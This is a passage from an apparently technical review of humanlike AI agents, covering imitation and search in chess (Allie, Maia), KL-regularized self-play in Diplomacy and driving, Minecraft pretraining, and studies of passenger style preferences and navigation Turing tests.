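In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) treated a game as a sequence of words, with 1,968 possible moves as the vocabulary. Their model, Allie, is a transformer with 355 million parameters. They started Allie from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022, balanced across ratings.

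Each game begins with two tokens for the players' ratings. Instead of learning a separate token for every rating, Allie blends two learned ones:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A rating k of 1750 gives an equal blend of the weak and strong tokens, and a rating of 2500 gives one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Games at every level help train both tokens, so the model can handle ratings for which it has few examples.

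Allie matched 55.7 per cent of the human players' moves on a test set of 884,049 blitz positions, compared with 51.6 per cent for whichever Maia network was closest to the player's rating. It also predicts who will win and how long the person will think, and its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human player resigned, and in 0.1 per cent of those where the player carried on.

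### Predicting a 1900-rated player and playing like one

A model that predicts 1900-rated players well can still play much better or much worse than 1900.

A network trained to imitate 1100-rated players may play better than they do because choosing the most probable move avoids individual lapses. If 70 per cent of these players notice an attack on their knight and 30 per cent overlook it, a network that always plays the most probable move saves the knight every time. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 network to facing a committee of 1100-rated players. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this network had a blitz rating of 1487.

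Sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities restores the lapses. Allie played this way, with its rating input set to match each opponent, and performed at a rating of 1134 against 1100-rated people. But sampling matches individual human moves less often than choosing the top move does. In blitz games, Siu and Istead found that Allie's top move matched the human's 56 per cent of the time and that Allie gave the human's move an average probability of 44 per cent, which is how often a sampled move would match.

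At high levels the model tends to play worse than the people it imitates. Strong players avoid many blunders by calculating what happens next, whereas the model chooses a move without exploring the replies. Move-matching accuracy counts every move equally, although a single move can decide a game. Suppose a 2500-rated player makes a losing blunder on 0.5 per cent of moves and the model does so on 2 per cent. Over 40 moves, the chance of at least one blunder is 18 per cent for the player and 55 per cent for the model. The extra blunders would barely affect accuracy, because they make up only 1.5 per cent of moves.

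Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents into 200-point bands and compared each system's performance rating with its opponents' average rating. The table gives the average and largest differences and the performance at each end of the scale.

| System | Average error | Largest error | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
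|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Maia and the sampled version of Allie were roughly evenly matched with players rated below 2100, but they scored only about 12 per cent of the points against players rated above 2400.

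### Searching where a person would think

Allie's search explores lines of play from the current position, one at a time. At each step s along a line, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's estimate of how likely a person is to play the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average predicted result of the lines that began with it. The constant c sets the weight given to P. A natural-looking capture has a high P, so the search tries it early. If the lines that follow lead to positions with poor predicted results, Q falls and the search tries other moves. The network learns to predict results from the outcomes of human games, so its training doesn't require a chess engine.

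The number of lines averages 50 and is proportional to the thinking time that Allie predicts for a person. A position that would take a person twice as long as average therefore gets about 100 lines, and an obvious recapture gets only a few.

This adaptive search raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points, to 2528, but raised its move-matching accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. Spreading the same total effort evenly across positions gave the same accuracy but a performance of only 2318, which suggests that the extra effort matters most in a few critical positions. Against 1100-rated players, search made Allie slightly too strong.

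Search can also make predictions of human moves worse. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a small search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so Maia plays without search. The effect seems to depend on the player's skill level as well as the system's design, since search improved Allie's accuracy only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

People who played Allie liked its humanlike mistakes but complained about its blunders late in the game and its long pauses over forced moves. They knew it was a program, so their comments are weak evidence of whether it could pass for a person.

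### The most accurate predictors in 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its attention layers add a term that depends on the board position and links squares according to how pieces move, so a rook's square can have a strong link to the far end of its file. Its training data were Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025, resampled so that all skill levels counted equally. The table compares models on Allie's test set.

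| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions as input. Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2 because they expected little effect on human choices. Monroe and colleagues found that including these positions improved accuracy substantially, presumably because recent moves reveal what a player is planning.

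Siu and Istead's model, UniMaia, lets users select a skill level with a written request, which can also specify an opening. It keeps a strong engine's network fixed and adds a language model whose output adjusts the choice of move. On such requests, UniMaia matched 55.9 per cent of moves and Allie matched 53.9 per cent, although Allie did not receive all the information in the requests. When the input was only a rating and time limit, Allie's match rate was about one percentage point higher than UniMaia's.

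UniMaia drifts back towards stronger play when set to a rating far below those in its training data. Because Lichess sets a minimum rating, the training games include no players rated below 600. The likely cause of the drift is the underlying engine network, which takes over where the model has too few weak players to learn from.

Human data is also scarce at the top of the scale. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, checked the accounts behind his Lichess data and found that bots and accounts flagged for rule-breaking supplied at least 76 per cent of the unfiltered positions from players rated above 3000. A model trained on those games without a filter would learn to imitate engine play labelled as elite human play. After he removed these accounts, his test set for that level contained 105 people.

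Carlson used Maia-3 to propose 16 moves, had Stockfish evaluate each one, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. To isolate the engine's contribution, he trained two versions of the network on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6 per cent for those rated above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's preferred move failed tactically and the human player avoided it. This supports the view that imitation without calculation is inadequate at the highest skill levels.

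The fully trained version raised accuracy for players above 3000 from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent. A small part of the gain came from information about the individual player. Carlson also reports that loss fell by less than 1 per cent for players below 2800, but he supplied engine evaluations for them only in rapid games, a small share of the data. The jump at 2800 is therefore weak evidence about whether calculation matters for slightly weaker players.

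### Models of one player

A rating measures how well people play, but not how they differ from others at the same level. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) fine-tuned Maia separately on the games of individual players. The personal models predicted their players' moves better than the general model did for every kind of move, including large mistakes. A coach could use such a model to find a student's typical errors.

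According to Carlson's review of that work, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games from the player. With about 1,000 games, it was ineffective and often did worse than the general model. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reduced the requirement to about 20 games. Its method finds which of a fixed set of well-documented players a new player resembles, then uses that match as the starting point for the new player's embedding.

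The gains may be smaller with a stronger starting model. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average improvement of only 0.5 per cent from fine-tuning Maia-2 on individual players, and treats this as a sign that move accuracy is a poor measure of style. Most moves in a game are ones many players would choose, so a habit that appears twice a game hardly affects the average. Monroe and colleagues note that other researchers have still identified players reliably from just a few games.

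Carlson gave each player a list of 32 numbers and kept the rest of his model fixed. This reduced the loss by 1.4 per cent for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3 per cent for those near 2500, perhaps because weaker players choose among a wider range of moves. For newcomers, the numbers began to help after about 60 moves, or two games. They contained little information about a player's rating, so they seem to describe style more than skill.

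### Playing better than everyone in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines how far a model can outplay the people it learned from, a question raised by the committee effect. The team trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated below a cap. The models received the games as text, without ratings or a picture of the board. The team then varied the sampling temperature, which at low values concentrates play on the most probable move.

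Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature close to zero. The model trained with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the strongest players in its training data, and at normal temperature none of the models did.

The theory behind this assumes that several players each supply an equal share of the data in every position, so a perfect imitator learns the average of their move probabilities. If each move has a fixed value, the imitator's expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the imitator instead favors the moves with the highest average probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the imitator beats the best player at a sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always playing its most probable move.

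Suppose there are four players and four kinds of position, with four legal moves in each. Each player knows the best move in a different kind of position and guesses in the other three, so each finds the best move 44 per cent of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other three guess evenly, so the average of the four gives the best move a probability of 44 per cent and each of the others 19 per cent. Sampling from this average does no better than any of the players. But the best move is always the most probable, so a model that picks the most probable move is right every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 finds the best move 64 per cent of the time, and at 0.25, 91 per cent.

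The players don't need different areas of knowledge. One player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random would be enough, because those random errors are also spread across many different moves.

In real games, the improvement varied between positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the model with the 1000 cap and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each move. Near-zero temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose the same move as Stockfish in 30 per cent of positions, up from 23 per cent. As with Allie's search, a few critical moves account for much of the difference in strength.

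Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found less variation as the cap rose. In their interpretation, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The measurements cover mainly openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once in the data.

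The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that a small model not given the board position has trouble getting much beyond 1500, regardless of who it learns from. All the ratings came from games against Stockfish, whose levels the team had rated in games against Maia, so the models' ratings against people could differ.

Lowering the temperature makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall for a trap and 40 per cent avoid it, an agent that samples its moves in those proportions avoids it 40 per cent of the time, while one that always plays the most probable move falls for it every time. A good move that only 5 per cent of players find is lost in the same way, as prompt overtaking was in the driving example. To select that move, the agent needs something that raises its probability, such as a higher rating input, a reward or a search.

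Allie's results suggest that this limit matters at expert level. Against 2500-rated players, removing scattered errors by always taking the top move raised its performance from 2136 to 2260, about a third of the gap to its opponents. Search closed the rest.

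## Gaining strength while staying close to human behaviour

Search made Allie stronger while its moves stayed as humanlike as before, but agents that optimise for results often drift away from human play. In chess, this drift matters only to someone who wants a humanlike opponent, because a good enough strategy in a two-player contest works against anybody. On a road, or in a game with alliances, an agent depends on people understanding what it is doing, so strange behaviour can make it perform worse.

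### How self-play loses human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players reveal their orders at the same time, and units can support those of another player, so success usually requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

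In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, meaning that it learned by playing copies of itself. An agent built on human games did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also struggled against six agents built on human games. DORA had evidently learned conventions that worked only with its own copies.

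Starting from an imitation policy doesn't prevent drift away from human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of self-play with networks first trained to imitate human games, and the agent still moved away from human play as training went on. Nothing in the reward keeps such an agent close to human play. Because all seven players are copies of the agent, any change in how it plays also changes which strategies earn reward.

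### A price on leaving the human policy

One remedy is an anchor policy, τ, a clone of human play that stays fixed while a second policy improves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave each player the utility

U(π) = u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

where u(π) is the expected reward of policy π against the other players, and λ is the price of each nat of departure from the anchor. If the opponents' policies are fixed, the best policy has the same form as the optimum for fine-tuning, with the probability of action a proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. But their method, piKL, does this reweighting during play and leaves the network unchanged.

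Suppose people in some position hold their ground 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, and attacking would raise the player's expected share of the final score by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the agent attacks 29 per cent of the time. At 0.01 it attacks 97 per cent of the time, and at 0.001 almost always. With a very large λ, it attacks about as often as people do.

In Diplomacy, Q depends on the actions of the other six players, who choose at the same time. piKL therefore works in rounds. It takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy, draws one per player, and calculates how well each of a player's candidate actions would have done against the other players' draws. A value network trained on human games estimates the value of the resulting positions. piKL then updates its estimates of Q, recomputes all seven policies and repeats, and the agent plays the average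 of its policies over the rounds. Jacob and colleagues proved that, in the long run, this average can't diverge from the anchor by more than D/λ nats, where D is an upper bound on the reward.

The chess and Go experiments didn't need a new algorithm, because the search formula that Allie uses already penalizes departures from the human policy. Its constant c sets the strength of that penalty, as λ does. The experiments searched 50 lines per move, starting from three of the Maia networks and from a network trained on about 73,000 professional Go games. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted.

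| Network | No search | Search, best value of c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The last column helps explain why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia less accurate. They used the parameters of a standard engine, and search loses accuracy when it gives the human policy too little weight. The best value of c was lower for the 1900 network than for the other two, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead and notice smaller differences between moves.

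With some settings, the network with search won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without search, and still predicted people's moves better. A 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points. That might be enough to bring the 1900 network up to the level of the players it imitates, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test the search against people. The network without search sampled its moves, so it made stray blunders that would have inflated the score.

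In Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders as well as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the anchor. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human orders less well but still beat search without a penalty by about 6 per cent in accuracy and 5 per cent in score. A likely reason the penalty improves results is that piKL applies it to every player, so the agent also predicts the other players' choices better.

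### Allowing for different kinds of player

Using a single λ for every player assumes that they all stick equally closely to human habit. Diplodocus, a 2022 agent by Bakhtin and colleagues, instead drew a separate λ for each player in every round of the search, from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The higher the value, the more closely the modelled player followed human habit rather than calculating. Diplodocus then chose its own move with λ at 0.0001, so it mostly pursued reward while modelling a good deal of human habit in the other players. On the first turn it used higher values, which made its openings more varied and more human.

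The team also used this search in self-play training. The anchor stayed fixed, while a second policy network learned to propose the moves that the search had chosen and a value network learned to estimate each position's value. The value network learned from games in which the players behaved roughly like people but made fewer blunders than a clone. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ at 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with λ at 0.0001 and 0.1.

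Both versions played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent. The ranks are by rating, among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
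| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

A person who played 13 games came second, with a score of 25 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people in the tournament, but it was clearly stronger than DORA. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

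BRBot had learned the best reply to a clone of human play. It ranked well here but lagged further behind Diplodocus in games among programs, with 18 per cent against Diplodocus's 28 or 29. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this partly to the clone's mistakes, since people are less likely than a clone to make terrible moves, and an agent that learns to exploit those moves will seldom meet opponents who make them.

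Diplodocus-High's network kept predicting human moves accurately as its score rose in training. But this accuracy was measured without the final search, which used a very low λ, so the agent's tournament moves were probably less human-like than the network's own choices.

### Keeping skills that have not yet paid off

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy can also help an agent explore. Jacob and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a 2019 StarCraft agent, used one for this reason and to preserve a variety of strategies. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest demonstration, an OpenAI project in Minecraft.

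Videos of people playing Minecraft don't record which keys they pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while a program logged their actions, and used these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting the next action from the past alone, because it doesn't require inferring the player's intentions. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, which the team then used for behaviour cloning.

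They next used reinforcement learning to make the agent craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a job that usually takes a skilled player more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each item needed along the way. OpenAI expected imitation of people to be a far better basis for exploration than random actions, and the results bear this out:

| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
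| Random network | To collect a few sticks, but never logs reliably |
| Pretrained model | Every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces |
| Pretrained model after more cloning of early-game videos | To craft an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, find diamonds in almost 20% and craft a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| The same, without the penalty | To collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables |

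People with the same goal and time limit obtained the last three items in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of episodes. A random agent would almost certainly fail at the first step, because collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attacks on a tree.

Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes. Baker and colleagues suggest that while the agent was learning to chop wood, the updates erased later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, before it could get any reward for using them. The penalty preserves such skills until they become useful, but it can't add skills that the pretrained model lacks or rarely uses. The agent that started directly from the pretrained model never learned to smelt iron, probably because the pretrained model smelted it too rarely, even when it had the materials.

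The early-game videos were a subset of the pretraining videos, so they showed the agent nothing new and only made the early skills more frequent. Immediately after training on recordings of people building houses, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as the pretrained model, compared with 2.5 times for the early-game videos. Yet in preliminary tests, reinforcement learning did better when it started from the early-game version. This resembles the result for the jumppad agent, where a narrow set of good examples raised competence at once but left reinforcement learning with less to work on.

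The team measured success, not similarity to human play, so it is unclear how human-like the final agent was. It did pick up some advanced human tricks, such as burning wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools.

### Self-play driving with an anchor

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, rely on shared conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) opens with the argument that self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer one side of the road. An agent surrounded by copies of itself may also drive closer to them than human reaction times would allow.

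Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned an anchor from 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained agents by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching their destinations, and minimised

L = (1 − λ) L_PPO + λ KL(τ ‖ π)

with λ at 0.06, where L_PPO is the usual loss of the PPO algorithm. With or without the penalty, the agents reached their destinations in about 93 per cent of runs when they met only copies of themselves in the training scenes. The difference appeared when the other cars replayed recordings of human drivers. The collision rate was then 24 per cent without the penalty and 10 per cent with it. Without the penalty, the policy's divergence from the anchor also kept growing throughout training, although the two kinds of agent earned similar rewards.

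On 10,000 new scenes with replayed humans, the collision rates were 27 and 15 per cent. The anchor by itself collided in 14 per cent of runs, about as often as the agent trained with it. But it left the road in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent for the agent, and reached its destination in only 44 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the agent.

The slow simulator limited training to 200 scenes and about 140 million steps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), by a team that included both researchers, used a much faster simulator and ran 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

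The team cloned anchors from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings of Waymo's drivers. They then trained a new policy, starting from random behaviour, with a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also applied a penalty of λ KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = 0.075, calculated in the situations that the new policy reached. The anchor can therefore correct the policy in situations that the recorded drivers seldom encountered, although its predictions there may be poor.

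The table gives percentage failure rates on 10,000 scenes held out of training. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other road user was in front and the agent was moving towards it. SMART is the imitation model of traffic that Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned, and the table shows its results after extra closed-loop training.

| Training | Human driving | Collisions in self-play | Collisions with replayed humans | Of these, at fault | Off-road with replayed humans |
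|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

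Anchoring the agent to half an hour of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions to a third. It also doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of runs that reached the destination without an accident hardly changed (96.7 per cent without the anchor and 96.8 with it). Some of the extra off-road driving may come from the recordings, since about 1 per cent of the recorded drives leave the mapped road when the simulator replays them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also saw more off-road driving as they raised λ, and attributed it to the anchor's poorer actions.

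The trade-off still looks worthwhile because the anchored agents' collisions were also less severe. Without an anchor, 23 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 2 per cent with an anchor.

The unanchored agents differed from people mainly because they hurried. Standard reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which favours arriving early, so they finished in an average of 3.8 seconds, while the anchored agents took 6.4. The unanchored agents' average distance from the recorded position was 13.3 metres along the route but only 2.4 metres to the side. The anchor reduced these to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The anchored agents also kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions. A developer could perhaps get some of this by rewarding a normal speed, but the number of hand-written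 rewards grows quickly. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play project, used nine.

### How much human data an anchor needs

These results suggest that a car can learn normal driving behaviour without a large corpus. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours of driving brought little further improvement, and the realism score on Waymo's benchmark stayed at about 0.725, compared with 0.680 without an anchor.

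The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the anchor learned to copy. Self-play also used road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 scenes, taken from 125 hours of recordings. This extra data mattered a great deal. With a 30-minute anchor but only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14 per cent. Maps and positions are much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but they still give the agent information about where people start and want to go.

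The advantage over imitation also shrinks in difficult traffic. In the 200 held-out scenes where the most paths crossed, agents with anchors of 30 minutes or more caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 2.7 per cent for SMART, with 52 days of data, and 4.9 per cent for self-play without an anchor.

Even a poor anchor can be useful. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used large traffic models as anchors for a very small driving policy. The weakest anchor had a realism score of 0.636, but the policy trained with it scored 0.732, about the same as policies trained with much better anchors. A self-play agent is trained on the results of its own actions, so it can learn to avoid actions the anchor favours when they lead to crashes.

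Minecraft needed far more human data than driving. Models pretrained on fewer than 5,000 hours of play never crafted a table, and only the model pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools after fine-tuning. Agents can learn to drive competently through self-play with a simple reward, so they need recordings only to learn which competent way of driving is customary. In Minecraft, reinforcement learning alone made no progress, so agents had to learn the skills themselves from the recordings.

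A small anchor is also a poor source of unusual styles. If one recording in 50 shows a car stuck behind a cyclist, 200 recordings contain about four such cases. If 5 per cent of drivers overtake promptly, the chance that at least one of those four drivers does is less than one in five. A developer who wants to choose among styles still needs a large corpus, or one collected with those styles in mind.

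### What the penalty does to rare styles

A penalty for behaving unlike people may suppress styles that few people have, including ones that work better than the usual styles. How much it suppresses them depends on the form of the penalty.

The harshest form rewards the agent for actions that are likely under the anchor. Suppose 70 per cent of people wait behind a cyclist and 30 per cent pass. An agent that copies these proportions earns an average log-probability of −0.61, while one that always waits earns −0.36, so the reward encourages the agent never to pass. A penalty on KL(π ‖ τ) also rewards variety, so the agent does best by matching the human proportions. Chang and colleagues found that the likelihood reward made behaviour less varied and did little for realism, while the KL penalty preserved variety and improved realism.

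Under a KL penalty, a rare behaviour can become common if it earns enough extra reward. The required amount depends on the direction of the divergence. Jacob and colleagues used KL(π ‖ τ) in Diplomacy, but the search in chess and both driving studies with small anchors use KL(τ ‖ π). For a single choice, the optimum under the second form is

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (ν − Q(a))

where ν is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows how much more reward a behaviour must earn than its alternative if people choose it 5 per cent of the time.

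| Target share | Penalty KL(π ‖ τ) | Penalty KL(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9λ | 1.8λ |
| 90% | 5.1λ | 9.4λ |
| 99% | 7.5λ | 95λ |

The second form gives a smaller penalty than the first for raising a rare behaviour's share to half, but a very large one for eliminating the common behaviour. It therefore suits a traffic simulator, which should contain many kinds of driver, better than a car that should overtake promptly every time.

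The chess results suggest that the penalty can still allow rare behaviour when it is better. Search improved each Maia network's predictions most for players rated above those the network had learned from, so the moves that search promoted were often ones that stronger people play.

A style that earns no extra reward gets no such help. Apart from the discount for arriving later, the driving agents receive the same +1 whether they overtake promptly or wait, so the anchor largely determines how often they do each. The anchor can also blur two styles together. In the 2026 study, it predicts forward movement, sideways movement and turning separately. If half of the drivers speed up and move out while the other half slow down and stay in lane, separate predictions assign a probability of one quarter to speeding up and staying in lane, the only combination that hits the cyclist, and self-play has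 to correct this.

Both driving studies used one anchor for every agent. Since half an hour of driving was enough to change how an agent drove, a developer could try recording a few hours of each desired style, making an anchor from each set of recordings, and training one agent with each anchor. The penalty would then pull each agent towards its chosen style instead of the usual one, although a few hours of bold driving would probably also teach an agent some of those drivers' mistakes.

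## Whether people want the style that was selected

Tests of a selected style usually compare the model with a target that its developers chose. TrajHF and Drive My Way both tested their models this way, so their results didn't show whether people would want to ride in a car that drove in the selected style.

Driving can be human-like, resemble one person's habits, be safe, or be what that person prefers, and these don't always coincide. For example, squeezing past cyclists is human-like and may be a driver's habit, but it isn't safe, and that driver might hate being a passenger when someone else does it.

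### Passengers and their own driving

Many projects on personal driving styles assume that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four situations from the track, such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at a junction.

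The students experienced each situation in four styles: their own recorded driving, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had prepared. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. To keep them from recognizing it, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's steering.

The team scored defensiveness from features such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but the difference was clear in only two of the four situations. In the lane change behind a slowing car, their preferred style was on average more aggressive than their own, because several had left more room than even the prepared defensive car did.

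The students also had trouble recognising their own driving style. Depending on the situation, 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify it, compared with the 75 per cent expected from guessing among four styles. One student, riding through a replay of their own lane change, thought the car had left more room than they would have. Yet at least 80 per cent preferred whichever style they believed was closest to theirs. In defensiveness, the preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

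These correlations don't show which belief came first. People may want a car that drives the way they think they drive, or they may like a style and then assume it must be theirs. In both cases, recordings of a person's driving are a poor guide to what that person wants as a passenger. A planner like Dong and colleagues', tuned to copy one driver, could copy that driver perfectly and still disappoint its owner. Passengers' comparisons would be a better source of labels. *MAVERIC* (2023) instead proposes starting from the user's own style and making it more or less aggressive.

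A study of fifteen students choosing among four styles in a stationary simulator can't establish what most passengers want, but other studies had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) used a simulator to test preferences for how cars position themselves in the lane. Most people preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred their own style. Many misclassified their own style and gave it mediocre ratings. *MAVERIC* also reviews an experiment in which a hidden person drove a supposedly automated car, and people trusted the car more when it drove defensively. In another study it reviews, aggressive drivers preferred defensive driving even more strongly than other people did.

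A preliminary analysis of 206 survey responses in *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) found that people's attitudes to automated cars did not correlate with their own driving errors and risk-taking. The correlation with trust was 0.12, which could be due to chance. The survey measured general attitudes, not preferences between driving styles, but it doesn't support the idea that bold drivers are keener on automation.

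People may also want to choose the style themselves. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) asked 126 people how much autonomy an in-car assistant should have for various functions. On average, they wanted less autonomy for changing the driving mode (1.73) and overtaking (1.48) than for giving a weather update (2.77). A car that switched styles without asking might therefore annoy passengers even when it correctly inferred which style they preferred.

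These results could differ in real traffic, since a passenger in a simulator feels no acceleration and faces no danger. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticise earlier research for relying on surveys and simulators, recruiting too many technology enthusiasts and studying drivers instead of passengers. They ran field studies with automated vehicles and 144 participants to find out which signals reveal how passengers feel. Breathing, camera images and voice proved reliable and practical. Such signals could one day provide feedback on driving style during the ride, although a tense passenger may be reacting to the traffic rather than to how the car drives.

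### Telling players from programs

A game designer may care more about whether a bot seems human than about whether it resembles a particular player. The usual method for checking this is a version of the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a person from a machine.

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) built such a test for movement in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*. Sixty judges watched pairs of short videos of a character running to a target on a game map, apparently in the same game as the jumppad experiment. In six of the ten pairs, a person controlled one character and an agent the other, and the judges had to pick the one more likely to be human. Both agents learned through reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. One received only numbers such as its position and the direction of the target, while the other also received a coarse depth image.

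Judges picked the person over the agent given only numbers 77 per cent of the time, and over the agent given the depth image 84 per cent of the time. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the one given the depth image more human-like. Differences in the judges and videos may explain this, but it suggests that an agent's score on such a test depends partly on what it is compared with.

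Devlin and colleagues also trained classifiers to replace the judges. The best ones distinguished people from agents 85 per cent of the time, but they were bad at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which a developer would need to know to improve an agent step by step. The team advises against using such a classifier as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

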